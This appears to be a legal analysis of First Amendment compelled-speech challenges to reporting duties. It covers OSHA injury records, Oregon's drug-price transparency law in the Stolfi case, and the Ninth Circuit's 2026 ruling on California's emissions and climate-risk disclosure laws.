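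The two rulings established that a company can have a privacy interest in a document that exists only because the government required it. In practice they hardly hindered OSHA, because an inspector can get a subpoena. A company that objects can ask a judge to review the subpoena before handing anything over. Neither court doubted that OSHA could make employers keep the log.

The rulings also do not easily extend to electronic filing, where no inspector visits. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may demand reports from a company if the agency has the authority to ask, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A yearly injury count comfortably meets those conditions if the statute authorises it. The Oklahoma plaintiffs did not raise the Fourth Amendment.

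### Missing reports and missing injuries

Many employers don't file their injury summaries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that employers submitted summaries for 35 percent of the workplaces that had to report for 2016, 42 percent for 2017 and 46 percent for 2018. The Labor Department's inspector general put the average share of missing reports at 59 percent for 2016 to 2020, and repeated that figure in a November 2026 report, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

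OSHA has trouble enforcing the duty to file because it can't tell which workplaces the duty covers. At the time of the 2023 audit, it was sending 20,000 to 30,000 reminder postcards a year to a pool of about 500,000 possible offenders. The cards went out three or four months after the deadline, which left OSHA only two or three months to issue citations, since a 2012 D.C. Circuit ruling limits it to six months from a violation. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General also noted that employers have a reason not to file, because a workplace with no summary on record is less likely to be selected for inspection. OSHA inspected 67 Amazon sites with 250 or more employees between late 2016 and 2021, and according to the audit none of them had submitted injury data.

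An employer that fails to file a summary may still have kept a perfect log, so evidence of under-recording comes from the reports that employers did file. In the data for fiscal year 2020, the inspector general found 195 warehouses and online retailers with 100 to 1,935 employees that reported no injuries or illnesses. Warehouses averaged 4.8 cases per 100 workers that year. At that rate, a warehouse with 100 full-time employees would have less than a 1 percent chance of an injury-free year, and one with 1,935 would average about 93 cases. Some of the 195 may have been unusually safe or lucky, and online retailers report lower rates than warehouses, but it is hard to believe that all of these reports were accurate.

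OSHA has done little to check the accuracy of employers' records. As of 2023, its last audit dated from 2009 and covered data for 2006. ISHN's *Many injury/illness records are not reliable, according to government study* reports that GAO reviewed OSHA's audits in 2009 and concluded that they might not be adequate. Auditors did not routinely interview workers, who are most likely to know about an injury missing from the log. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed said they had faced pressure to give a worker less treatment than the injury needed. Lesser treatment can keep an injury out of the log, as when a cut is closed with strips instead of stitches.

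*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) compared several Michigan data sources, including workers' compensation claims. It estimated that the official national survey, which relies on employers' logs, missed up to 68 percent of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses.

This makes a decline in reported injuries and illnesses hard to interpret. In 2025 private employers reported the fewest in federal records dating back to 2003, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Private Employers Report Lowest Injury and Illness Count in Federal Records* (2026). Reported illnesses fell 26.1 percent in a year, and reported respiratory illnesses fell 67.6 percent. Fewer infections plausibly explain much of that decline, but the totals alone don't show whether workplaces became safer or reported less.

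### Whether publicity makes workplaces safer

The best evidence on publicity and workplace safety comes from press releases, not injury logs. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied those that OSHA issued about employers it had caught breaking safety rules. From 2009, OSHA generally issued one if the penalty exceeded about $40,000. Employers just above and just below that cutoff had committed similar violations, so Johnson could compare what happened at workplaces near them. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations at later inspections, and injuries fell too. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

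Those results show that publicity about safety can work, but a finding that an employer broke the law is more damaging than an injury count that implies no fault. They could also help a company challenge a disclosure duty by arguing, as in *NIFLA*, that the government could deliver the message itself, since OSHA's press releases worked without requiring employers to say anything.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied compelled disclosure more directly in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*. The 2010 statute that led to the conflict-minerals rule also required mine owners that filed with the SEC to include their safety records in reports to investors, although the mine safety agency had already published those records online. Compared with mines whose owners did not file, the affected mines had 11 percent fewer safety citations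 and 13 percent fewer injuries after the change, and their productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.

The government could use that study to answer the argument from *NIFLA*. If the information was already on a public website and injuries still fell when companies had to repeat it to investors, the companies' own disclosure had an effect that government publication did not. But the comparison is less reliable than Johnson's because mines owned by listed companies differ from other mines. For example, inspectors may have watched listed companies more closely after an explosion at one such company's mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010.

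Neither study tested the 2016 rule's premise that publishing injury logs would reduce injuries. The evidence for letting OSHA see the data is better. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examined a programme in which OSHA used employers' injury reports to list dangerous workplaces, then inspected some of them at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by making better use of the injury reports it already had. It could do all of this without publishing the reports, and publication was the part of the 2016 rule that the business groups had attacked as compelled speech.

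## Oregon's drug-price reports: a reporting duty challenged and upheld

Drug companies pursued a compelled-speech claim against Oregon until the courts ruled on it, unlike the business groups that sued OSHA. They won in the trial court in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The majority discussed for about 20 pages whether a report to an agency deserves more lenient review than a message to the public, but decided the case without settling the question.

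### What companies file and what Oregon publishes

Oregon passed the Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act (HB 4005) in February 2018. A manufacturer must report on a drug if its list price is at least $100 for a month's supply, or for a shorter course of treatment, and rose by 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. A drug that doubled from $45 to $90 a month would not qualify because its price is still below $100.

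The report goes to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services. It consists mostly of figures, including the drug's launch price and yearly increases over five years, its revenue and profit, the cost of making and marketing it, and the ten highest prices paid abroad. The company must also name any generic version.

The lawsuit was mainly about another item, "the factors that contributed to the price increase". Under the department's 2019 rule, a company had to give a "narrative description and explanation" of all the major reasons, financial or not, for raising the price and for choosing the amount. A company that breaks the law risks fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to the industry's request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Kedem, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026).

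The department must post the reports online, but it withholds trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires publication. By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. Morgan (2026), in the Washington Legal Foundation article *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, compares the harm of disclosure to corporate espionage. But when the Ninth Circuit ruled, the department had never published anything that a company claimed as a trade secret, though the state's lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced that restraint.

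### The ruling for the industry and the reversal

Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug makers' trade association, sued in December 2019. District Judge Michael Mosman classified the reports as commercial speech but refused to apply Zauderer review. He objected to making companies speak on a controversial topic and justify their side of it, not to the narrative explanations as such.

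Mosman therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and Oregon lost because it had no evidence that the reports would reduce drug prices. He struck down the whole reporting requirement, including the duty to report plain sales figures, although PhRMA's motion had challenged only the duty to give reasons.

The Ninth Circuit reversed him on 26 August 2025. Judge Lucy Koh wrote the opinion, which Judge Jennifer Sung joined. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the speech claim.

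### Why the reports counted as commercial speech

Besides asking whether speech proposes a transaction, courts consider three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. An Oregon report refers to a product, but it is not an advertisement, and the company files it only because the law requires it.

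Koh treated the factors as a starting point and relied on the Ninth Circuit's broader reading, which also covers information about an actual or potential transaction. The reports describe drugs that are for sale, and the legislature wanted the reports to help buyers negotiate discounts. Oregon itself is one of those buyers and spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on prescription drugs for people in Medicaid and its children's health programme. Koh added that the required information has no expressive meaning apart from the sale of drugs.

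Koh saw the reasons for a price increase as historical fact, because a company only has to say what it considered. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be a sufficient answer. Koh also pointed out that businesses often explain price increases voluntarily, and cited a restaurant menu with a surcharge for expensive eggs.

Bea replied that nobody buying a Ford pickup expects the dealer to disclose Ford's tariff forecasts and its estimates of competitors' prices. The short answer Oregon's lawyer suggested would be enough only if it were true. A company that raised a price because it expected tariffs to hurt its foreign rivals would have to say so, and it might also have to reveal how large an increase it thought the public would tolerate.

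The judges disagreed most sharply about *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the 2024 decision on social media reports. Koh argued that the case was different because defining hate speech is political, unlike explaining a drug price. Bea countered by citing a 2024 Gallup poll in which 47 percent of respondents ranked reducing drug costs among the most important issues for their vote. He also noted that California asked companies only about their existing policies, and that a company without one could write "not applicable".

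Bea is right that Oregon's rule demanded more explanation than California's law did. Koh's distinction must therefore depend on the subject matter, and judges may disagree about which subjects are political. Her better answer was that commercial speech stays commercial even if it touches on a public debate, as the Supreme Court held in *Bolger*.

Bea did not object to some of the figures, such as prices and revenue. But he grouped costs and profits with the pricing reasons, because he thought asking mainly about costs implied that only higher costs could justify a higher price. Koh responded that nutrition labels would then face strict scrutiny too, since the government chooses what they list. Bea's argument would also threaten hazard reports, because agencies choose their categories too.

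### How the law passed intermediate scrutiny

Koh did not decide whether Zauderer review applied, because she concluded the law would pass even the harder test. She accepted that Oregon had a substantial interest in helping buyers negotiate in a market where sellers know much more than they do.

Mosman had wanted evidence that the reports would lower prices. Koh answered that Oregon had never claimed they would. The state aimed to give buyers information and bargaining power, and she thought it common sense that publishing data on prices and costs would do that.

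In a footnote, Koh mentioned evidence from Vermont, which passed a similar law in 2016. Over the next four years, the number of drugs with price increases large enough to trigger a report fell by 79 percent. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) objects that this is only a correlation and that Oregon never introduced it as evidence. Companies could also have kept their increases just below the threshold, which would reduce the number of reports without saving patients much money.

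PhRMA's lawyers also call Koh's reasoning circular. They argue that if the government's goal is to give people information they lack, every disclosure law achieves it. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, made the same point in the 2014 case on country-of-origin meat labels. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit had held that consumer concern alone did not justify making dairy companies disclose the use of a growth hormone in cows.

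Koh agreed that consumer curiosity is generally not enough, and she tied Oregon's interest to fair bargaining. That only narrows the problem, because almost any fact about a product could help somebody bargain. Agencies that collect hazard reports would still welcome her approach, because showing that a report informs people is easier than showing that it prevents accidents.

On the last part of the test, PhRMA argued only that the law was too narrow because it left out other businesses that affect drug prices, such as pharmacy benefit managers, which handle drug coverage for health plans. A similar gap had counted against California in *NIFLA*. Koh replied that a government may tackle a problem piece by piece. She also considered it less intrusive for a state to publish information itself than to make a company deliver it to the public.

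### The trade-secret claim

PhRMA also argued that publishing a trade secret would take a company's property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. All three judges rejected this claim. Koh relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could not expect secrecy for data it had submitted under a law that allowed disclosure. PhRMA had challenged every possible use of the public-interest exception at once, so a company could still sue if Oregon published a particular secret. PhRMA's lawyers fear that the same reasoning would defeat such a suit.

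### What the court held about reports to agencies

Koh used the term "government reporting requirement" for a duty to file information with an agency, even if the agency then publishes it. She contrasted this with a duty to tell other private parties something directly, such as a health warning for customers. The parties proposed different ways to review government reporting requirements:

| | Starting point | Exception |
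|---|---|---|
| PhRMA's approach | Strict scrutiny | Less scrutiny if the report is commercial speech |
| Oregon's approach | No presumption of strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny if the report must state a political or ideological view |

Koh gave several reasons for preferring Oregon's approach. But she wrote that the court did "not need to fully resolve" whether *X Corp.* required PhRMA's approach, because the law survived under both.

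The court therefore held that Oregon's reports are commercial speech and that the law would pass intermediate scrutiny if that test applied. It left open whether the more lenient Zauderer review applies instead, and it did not hold that intermediate scrutiny applies to all government reporting requirements.

Kedem and colleagues tell the Supreme Court that the panel made intermediate scrutiny the standard for all requirements to report "product-specific" information. That overstates the ruling, because Koh called her analysis "fact-cabined" and stressed the close link between these reports and drug sales. But the petition has some basis, because Koh also wrote that a reporting requirement is commercial speech if it is "closely tethered to the sale of a product" and helps consumers, and other courts can apply that reasoning to other products. According to PhRMA's reply brief, the judge in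 xAI's case applied it to AI training data in March 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page on *Stolfi* summarises the result more accurately, although the Chamber had supported PhRMA. It states that Oregon's reports are commercial speech and that the required pricing disclosures survive intermediate scrutiny. It does not mention a general rule for reporting requirements.

Bea dismissed Koh's preference for Oregon's approach as dicta, meaning remarks unnecessary to the result. Later panels usually don't have to follow dicta, but the Ninth Circuit sometimes treats well-reasoned dicta as binding. Bea rebutted Koh's remarks at length to prevent that.

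Koh named several existing duties to show how common such reports are:

| Who reports | Agency | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-exempt organisations | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Finances and activities |
| Corporations | SEC | Executive pay |
| Makers of certain chemicals | EPA | How the chemicals are used and processed |
| Medical device makers | FDA | Adverse events |

She also quoted *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), in which judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, thought it a mistake to subject thousands of routine reporting rules to extensive First Amendment analysis. As examples, they listed environmental spill reports, accident reports by transport companies, reports of corporate losses and tax returns. Neither list names any of the four older hazard duties, but the EPA and FDA examples closely resemble the Toxics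 Release Inventory and adverse-event reports for drugs.

Koh's discussion of Form 990, the annual return that charities file with the IRS, shows why the unresolved question matters. The return is not about a commercial transaction, so the requirement to file it would probably face strict scrutiny under PhRMA's approach. The requirements for chemical plants' accident plans and employers' injury logs could face it too. Oregon's approach would protect all these requirements, but the holding on commercial speech does little to protect them.

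### The case for lenient review

Oregon argued in its *Appellants Opening Brief* (2024) that a law requiring routine factual disclosure to the government needs only a rational basis, whether or not the disclosure is commercial speech. Koh found support in two decisions from other federal appeals courts.

One was *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the case about reports of large cash payments. Richard Sindel, a lawyer, had left out some details, and the IRS issued a summons for them. The Eighth Circuit rejected his speech claim, comparing the duty to report to the duty to give evidence in court, where people must speak because essential government operations depend on it.

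In the other, *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to filing quarterly lists of its holdings, which the SEC normally publishes. The manager could request an exemption, but might have to describe its investment strategy and explain how publication would hurt it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption procedure under a test close to rational basis, noting that the SEC was the only audience for the information in the request. The court did not rule on the public lists because it considered that challenge premature.

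Neither case settles what happens when an agency publishes a report, so Koh turned to the Supreme Court's *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had gone to charity. The Court struck down that requirement under strict scrutiny, but suggested the state could publish the financial forms fundraisers already had to file. This is the best Supreme Court support for Oregon's approach, because the suggestion would make little sense if the filing requirement had to survive strict scrutiny too.

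Koh also argued that PhRMA's approach gives odd results. If Oregon made companies announce price increases in their television advertisements, the announcements would probably count as commercial speech and get less scrutiny. A yearly report to an agency is less burdensome, yet it could face strict scrutiny because it does not look like an advertisement.

### The case against

The Supreme Court has never recognised government reporting requirements as a separate category subject to more lenient review. Kedem and colleagues argue that the Court allows reduced scrutiny only for compelled commercial speech. Bea quoted the warning in *NIFLA* that courts should be reluctant to create new categories of less protected speech. The remark in *Riley* also concerned a possible alternative, and the Court did not have to rule on a challenge to the filing requirement. Bea thought the fundraisers' figures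 were commercial speech anyway, because the share they keep is the price of their services.

Bea found the two appeals court decisions no more helpful. The investment manager in *Full Value Advisors* was asking for an exemption, so it had to give the SEC its reasons, in confidence. The information required in *Sindel* helped the government collect taxes and detect crime, whereas Bea did not think publishing drug companies' pricing strategies was an essential operation of government. In his view, *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta* had already settled the matter for the Ninth Circuit by applying strict scrutiny to reports filed with a state.

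Bea also feared that if courts reviewed reporting requirements leniently, a legislature that could not force a company to put a message on its products could instead make the company file that message with an agency, which would then publish it.

Koh answers that strict scrutiny would still apply to political or ideological statements, wherever a company had to make them. That would close much of the loophole, but judges would have to decide which statements are ideological. The judges disagreed about that in this case, with Bea finding much that was ideological in the reasons for a drug's price and Koh and Sung finding nothing.

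Even if courts reviewed compelled-speech claims leniently, the First Amendment would still limit what agencies can require in some filings. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names and addresses of their major donors. The Court relied on freedom of association, which would rarely help a company that has to report a chemical leak.

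The Tenth Circuit, which covers Utah and neighbouring states, took a middle course in *American Target Advertising v. Giani* (2000). It applied intermediate scrutiny to reports that Utah required from fundraising consultants, although charitable fundraising is fully protected speech. Utah had to justify the reports, and it succeeded because they helped to prevent fraud.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

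On 23 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case with a larger panel, and its mandate put the judgment into effect eight days later. PhRMA filed its petition on 20 February 2026. The case is now *PhRMA v. O'Day*, No. 25-1018.

Oregon initially waived its right to respond, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket. On 26 March xAI filed a brief. According to Morgan, xAI warned in it that the ruling would let governments demand any information they think consumers might find interesting. On 30 March the Court asked Oregon to respond.

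On 22 June the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, whether to hear the case, Law360 reported. The Court makes such requests for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. The request shows interest but does not commit the Court to taking the case. As of early December 2026, the Court does not appear to have acted on the petition.

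A change in Oregon's rule could make the Supreme Court less likely to take the case. According to Bea, the department amended the rule during the appeal and now asks companies to provide the narrative "voluntarily". PhRMA's *Petition Appendix* (2026) reprints the 2019 version. Bea thought the change made no difference, because the statute still requires companies to report the factors behind a price increase. But a list of factors is easier to defend as factual than a compulsory narrative, and the Solicitor General could advise the Court to wait for a clearer dispute. Meanwhile, *Stolfi* binds federal trial courts in the western states, including those that hear challenges to California's climate and AI laws.

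## California's climate reports: emissions data allowed, risk assessments blocked

Fourteen months after *Stolfi*, a different panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026). It let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions, or assessments of how climate change threatens a company's business.

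### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 7 October 2023. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, applies to American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their emissions every year in three categories, which the law firm note Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines in this way:

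- Scope 1 covers sources that the company directly owns or controls.
- Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys and uses.
- Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, from suppliers before the company makes its product to customers afterwards.

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027.

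SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, has a lower revenue threshold of $500 million. It requires companies to report publicly every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that these reports are mainly narrative rather than measurement. Companies must discuss who oversees climate risk, how they manage it and how their strategy would hold up in different scenarios. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

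### One company's emissions

Suppose a company with $1.5 billion in revenue makes frozen pizzas in California. Last year its ovens burned 10 million therms of natural gas, and each therm produces about 5.3 kg of carbon dioxide. Its trucks burned a million gallons of diesel, which produces 10.2 kg of carbon dioxide per gallon. It also bought 150,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that averages 0.2 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour.

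The company also spent $600 million on cheese, flour and other ingredients. It doesn't know what the farms emitted, so it multiplies its spending by an industry average, say 1 kg of emissions per dollar. It makes similar estimates for packaging, hired transport, supermarket freezers and its customers' ovens.

| Source | Scope | Tonnes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas for the ovens | 1 | 53,000 | Gas bills |
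| Diesel for its own trucks | 1 | 10,200 | Fuel receipts |
| Electricity | 2 | 30,000 | Electricity bills and grid average |
| Ingredients | 3 | 600,000 | Spending and industry average |
| Packaging, hired transport, shops and customers | 3 | 150,000 | Averages and assumptions |

Scope 3 makes up 89 percent of the total and is the least certain part. If the farms emitted 0.7 kg per dollar, the ingredients would account for 420,000 tonnes instead of 600,000, a difference of almost twice the company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. The company could ask the farms for better figures, but a small dairy may not have any. Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate Reporting* (2025), which compares the methods proposed in the United States and the European Union, describes measuring these emissions as controversial and unresolved.

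The Scope 1 figure is also a calculation, since nobody measures the carbon dioxide leaving the ovens. But the company knows how much gas it bought, and chemistry largely determines how much carbon dioxide that gas produces. The figure is therefore more reliable than many in the Toxics Release Inventory, such as an estimate of how much toluene vapour escaped through a factory's doors.

### The path to the appeals court

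In 2024, six business groups sued officials of the California Air Resources Board, which administers the laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* lists the American Farm Bureau Federation and the Western Growers Association among them. The laws could affect even farms too small to report, because a pizza maker that needed Scope 3 figures might ask them for data.

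The groups argued that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. Only the speech claim mattered in the appeal. In August 2025 District Judge Otis Wright refused to suspend either law, treating all the reports as commercial speech and finding that both laws would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. He also applied *Zauderer* review to SB 253, according to the case summaries in Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026).

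Companies' first SB 261 reports were due on 1 January 2026, so the groups applied to Justice Kagan for emergency relief on 10 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 25A561*, 2025). Eight days later the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal, without giving reasons, and left SB 253 in force. The groups then withdrew their application.

At the hearing in January 2026, the judges repeatedly raised the burden of Scope 3 reporting, according to the law firm Akin. One judge also asked how a company could discuss scenarios and the resilience of its strategy without making evaluative judgements, FBT Gibbons reported. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the result and dissented from the rest.

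### Why Scope 1 and 2 reports counted as commercial speech

The Chamber had argued that the climate reports were not tied to any product or transaction. Shoppers are unlikely to look up a food manufacturer's gas consumption before buying its products, so this argument was stronger than it would have been in *Stolfi*, where the reports described particular drugs and Oregon wanted to help buyers negotiate.

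Nguyen looked instead to capital markets, where high emissions may mean lower returns for investors and lenders. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of the disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". The emissions figures were also factual and concerned the company's own operations.

This reasoning could protect more reports than *Stolfi* does. Investors may well want to know that one explosion could ruin a chemical company, even though the plant's accident plan is not about a product. The Toxics Release Inventory is not about products either, yet Hamilton's study of its first publication found that share prices fell that day. A court that followed Nguyen could therefore classify many hazard reports as commercial speech. The reasoning could reach too far, because almost anything about a company can affect its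 share price. The main limit would have to be the requirement that the information be factual and about the company's own operations.

Scope 2 does not fit that requirement perfectly, because the pizza maker's electricity causes emissions at power stations that other companies own, just as its demand for cheese causes emissions at dairies. But the company controls how much electricity it uses and can read the amount on a bill, while it knows much less about how a farmer feeds cows. The distinction is sensible but one of degree, and a company challenging Scope 2 reporting separately would probably start with that argument.

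Like Judge Koh in *Stolfi*, Nguyen applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. The Ninth Circuit has thus twice upheld reporting requirements under the stricter test.

### The interests the court accepted, and the evidence for them

California offered three reasons for requiring Scope 1 and 2 reports. The court accepted two as substantial: giving investors accurate information that companies would otherwise withhold, and reducing emissions.

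The third interest was preventing companies from misleading the public, for example by advertising themselves as green while lobbying against climate legislation. The court rejected it because the record did not show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people, and because doing both is not inherently misleading. That seems right, since a company can sincerely want to cut its emissions and still oppose a particular bill. The rejection did not hurt the state's case, because the other two interests were enough.

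The Chamber argued that investors' "curiosity" cannot justify compelled speech and that no evidence showed the laws would meaningfully reduce emissions, as Morrison Foerster (2025) reported before the ruling. California had better evidence on emissions than Oregon had needed. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. For the pizza maker, that would be a reduction of roughly 6,500 to 7,500 tonnes a year.

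Some reported reductions may not be real, however. If the company sold its trucks and hired a haulage firm, it would cut its Scope 1 and 2 total by 11 percent without taking a truck off the road, because the 10,200 tonnes would move to Scope 3. This resembles the paper reductions in the Toxics Release Inventory. It is a good policy argument for requiring Scope 3 reports as well, since without them a company can improve its figures by outsourcing its most polluting work.

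The Chamber also argued that California could have legislated more narrowly, by covering only publicly traded companies or by estimating emissions itself. The court rejected both alternatives because private companies also borrow money and seek investors, and a state without access to a company's gas bills would probably produce worse estimates than the company would.

### Scope 3 and other companies' data

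The court classified Scope 3 reports differently, as noncommercial speech subject to strict scrutiny. It reasoned that they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" and are too weakly connected to the reporting company's own operations and its dealings with investors.

California then had to show that its law was narrowly tailored. As Morrison Foerster explains, the court thought a company could comply either by collecting data from its suppliers, contractors and customers or by relying on industry averages and other substitutes. In the court's view, neither method would be accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates.

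The court had found that the state's ability to make its own estimates was not enough reason to strike down Scope 1 and 2 reporting. Part of the difference is the legal test, because strict scrutiny is much less forgiving of a law when an alternative exists. But state estimates are also a better alternative for Scope 3, where the company adds little knowledge of its own. If the pizza maker multiplies its cheese purchases by an industry average, a state official who knew the purchases could do the same.

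Voluntary reporting is a less convincing substitute because companies with unusually high emissions have the most reason not to report. Investors would then know the least about the companies they most need to compare. That objection might have been enough to uphold the requirement under intermediate scrutiny.

The court doubted that investors needed Scope 3 figures because it thought those emissions had too remote an effect on a company's own risks. California can answer that a tax on farm methane would raise the price of cheese and hurt a pizza maker that owns no cows. That is a real financial risk, but a company's total Scope 3 figure is a crude measure of it, because the total combines emissions from farms, trucks and home ovens, and a new tax might affect only one of them.

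California had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. Such evidence would be hard to obtain, since few companies have had to report these figures for long. But the court applied strict scrutiny, which puts the burden of proof on the state, and the studies of Scope 1 and 2 reporting could not meet that burden.

The ruling does not necessarily endanger every report that contains other people's information. A drug maker's adverse-event report is about the company's own product and mostly passes on what others have already told the company. The pizza maker would have to seek out information about businesses it does not run, or make up a plausible figure from averages.

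### SB 261 and predictions about the future

SB 261 failed for a different reason. The majority held that it compels "subjective ideological assessments" and makes companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". According to Morrison Foerster, the court distinguished reports of past emissions from the predictive and normative judgements that SB 261 requires. The predictive judgements concern future legislation, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, and the normative ones concern how climate change should influence its business model and plans.

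The pizza maker's report might have to consider whether California will tax methane from dairies, whether drought will make wheat more expensive, and whether shoppers will turn against cheese. An inspector could not check the answers in the company's files. The company would then have to explain how its strategy deals with these risks. Directors who think the danger is exaggerated can say so, but they still have to discuss a subject the state chose, using its prescribed framework.

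California's interest in informing investors was not enough to uphold the law, because the state could have offered companies incentives to disclose their risks voluntarily. California also had not proved that the risk reports would lower emissions, and the court observed that the state could regulate emissions directly. Zauderer had similarly argued that the state had alternatives to requiring disclosure about fee agreements, but he lost on that point because his disclosure was commercial. Under strict scrutiny such an argument can succeed, even though an emission limit would cost most companies far more than writing a report.

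The best argument for SB 261 is that investors want predictions. Public companies already describe their main business risks in annual reports to the SEC, and those risks often include possible new laws. Nguyen treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because high emissions may signal lower returns, which is itself a prediction that depends on future taxes, fuel prices and customers.

But SB 261 requires the company to make that prediction, while SB 253 leaves it to the investor. A company can report 63,200 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions whatever its directors think about climate policy. Under the Toxics Release Inventory and adverse-event reporting, companies also mostly report data and leave the predictions to others.

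It is less clear how far the objection to predictions extends. SB 261 combined uncertain forecasts, value judgements, a politically contested subject and a framework prescribed by the state, so the court did not have to decide whether forecasts alone would trigger strict scrutiny. An EPA worst-case release scenario seems safe on any reading because it is a prescribed calculation. The alternative scenario in a risk management plan is harder to classify because it involves predictions, though about equipment such as valves and hoses rather than what legislators will do. The scope of the objection will also matter for AI laws that require developers to assess future risks.

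### Whether a number can assign blame

The Chamber objected to the figures as well as the narratives. It argued that the state can assign blame even through a number, because the state decides what to count and which company to attribute it to. It saw the laws as intended to embarrass companies. It argued in its emergency motion, quoted in Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, that the laws made companies "speak the State's preferred views on climate change".

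This argument is a serious one, because a government could embarrass almost anyone with a well-chosen statistic. A legislature that asks companies for their tonnes of carbon dioxide but not for the number of jobs they created shows which fact it considers important. Judge Bea had made a similar point about drug companies' costs and profits in his *Stolfi* dissent.

California and its supporters answer that companies already report this kind of data and remain free to comment on it. The pizza maker could publish its 93,200 tonnes next to a statement that its ovens are the most efficient in the industry, or that climate rules waste money. The conflict-minerals statement was struck down despite the same freedom, but that freedom helps more here because the company has less to disown. The majority stressed that companies did not have to "attribute culpability" for emissions, give them moral significance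 or endorse the state's climate policy.

That answer is persuasive for the gas burned in the company's own ovens. The Chamber's point is stronger for Scope 3, where the accounting rules include emissions from a farmer's cows in the pizza maker's total. Someone who reads that the company is "responsible" for 843,200 tonnes may not realise that other businesses and its customers produced most of those emissions. The same tonnes can also appear in the reports of the cheese factory, the haulage firm and the supermarket, so adding up companies' Scope 3 figures would count them several times.

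Federal reporting duties such as the Toxics Release Inventory support the state's claim that emissions figures are routine. EPA also began requiring large emitters to report their greenhouse gases in 2010, though in September 2025 it proposed to end most of that programme. Morrison Foerster's summary of the court's reasoning mentions neither duty. Comparing California's rules with these duties would have helped the state on Scope 1, since both duties cover a facility's own releases, but not on Scope 3 or SB 261.

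The parties had also argued about reports to agencies more generally. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply Brief Chamber v. Sanchez C.D. Cal* (2025) cites *Full Value Advisors*, one of the decisions that Koh used in *Stolfi* to argue for lenient review of such reports. The court distinguished the Scope 1 figures, which passed, from the Scope 3 figures, which failed, by their content. The audience for the reports cannot explain the different outcomes, because the same law required both sets of figures and companies would have reported them in the same way.

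### What the courts still have to decide

The Ninth Circuit ruled only on whether California could enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues. Both sides can still offer evidence in the trial court, and California could try to show that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions or affect investors' decisions. More evidence would help SB 261 less, because the main objection was to the kind of statement it requires. The panel's legal reasoning, including its decision that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech, already binds trial courts in the circuit.

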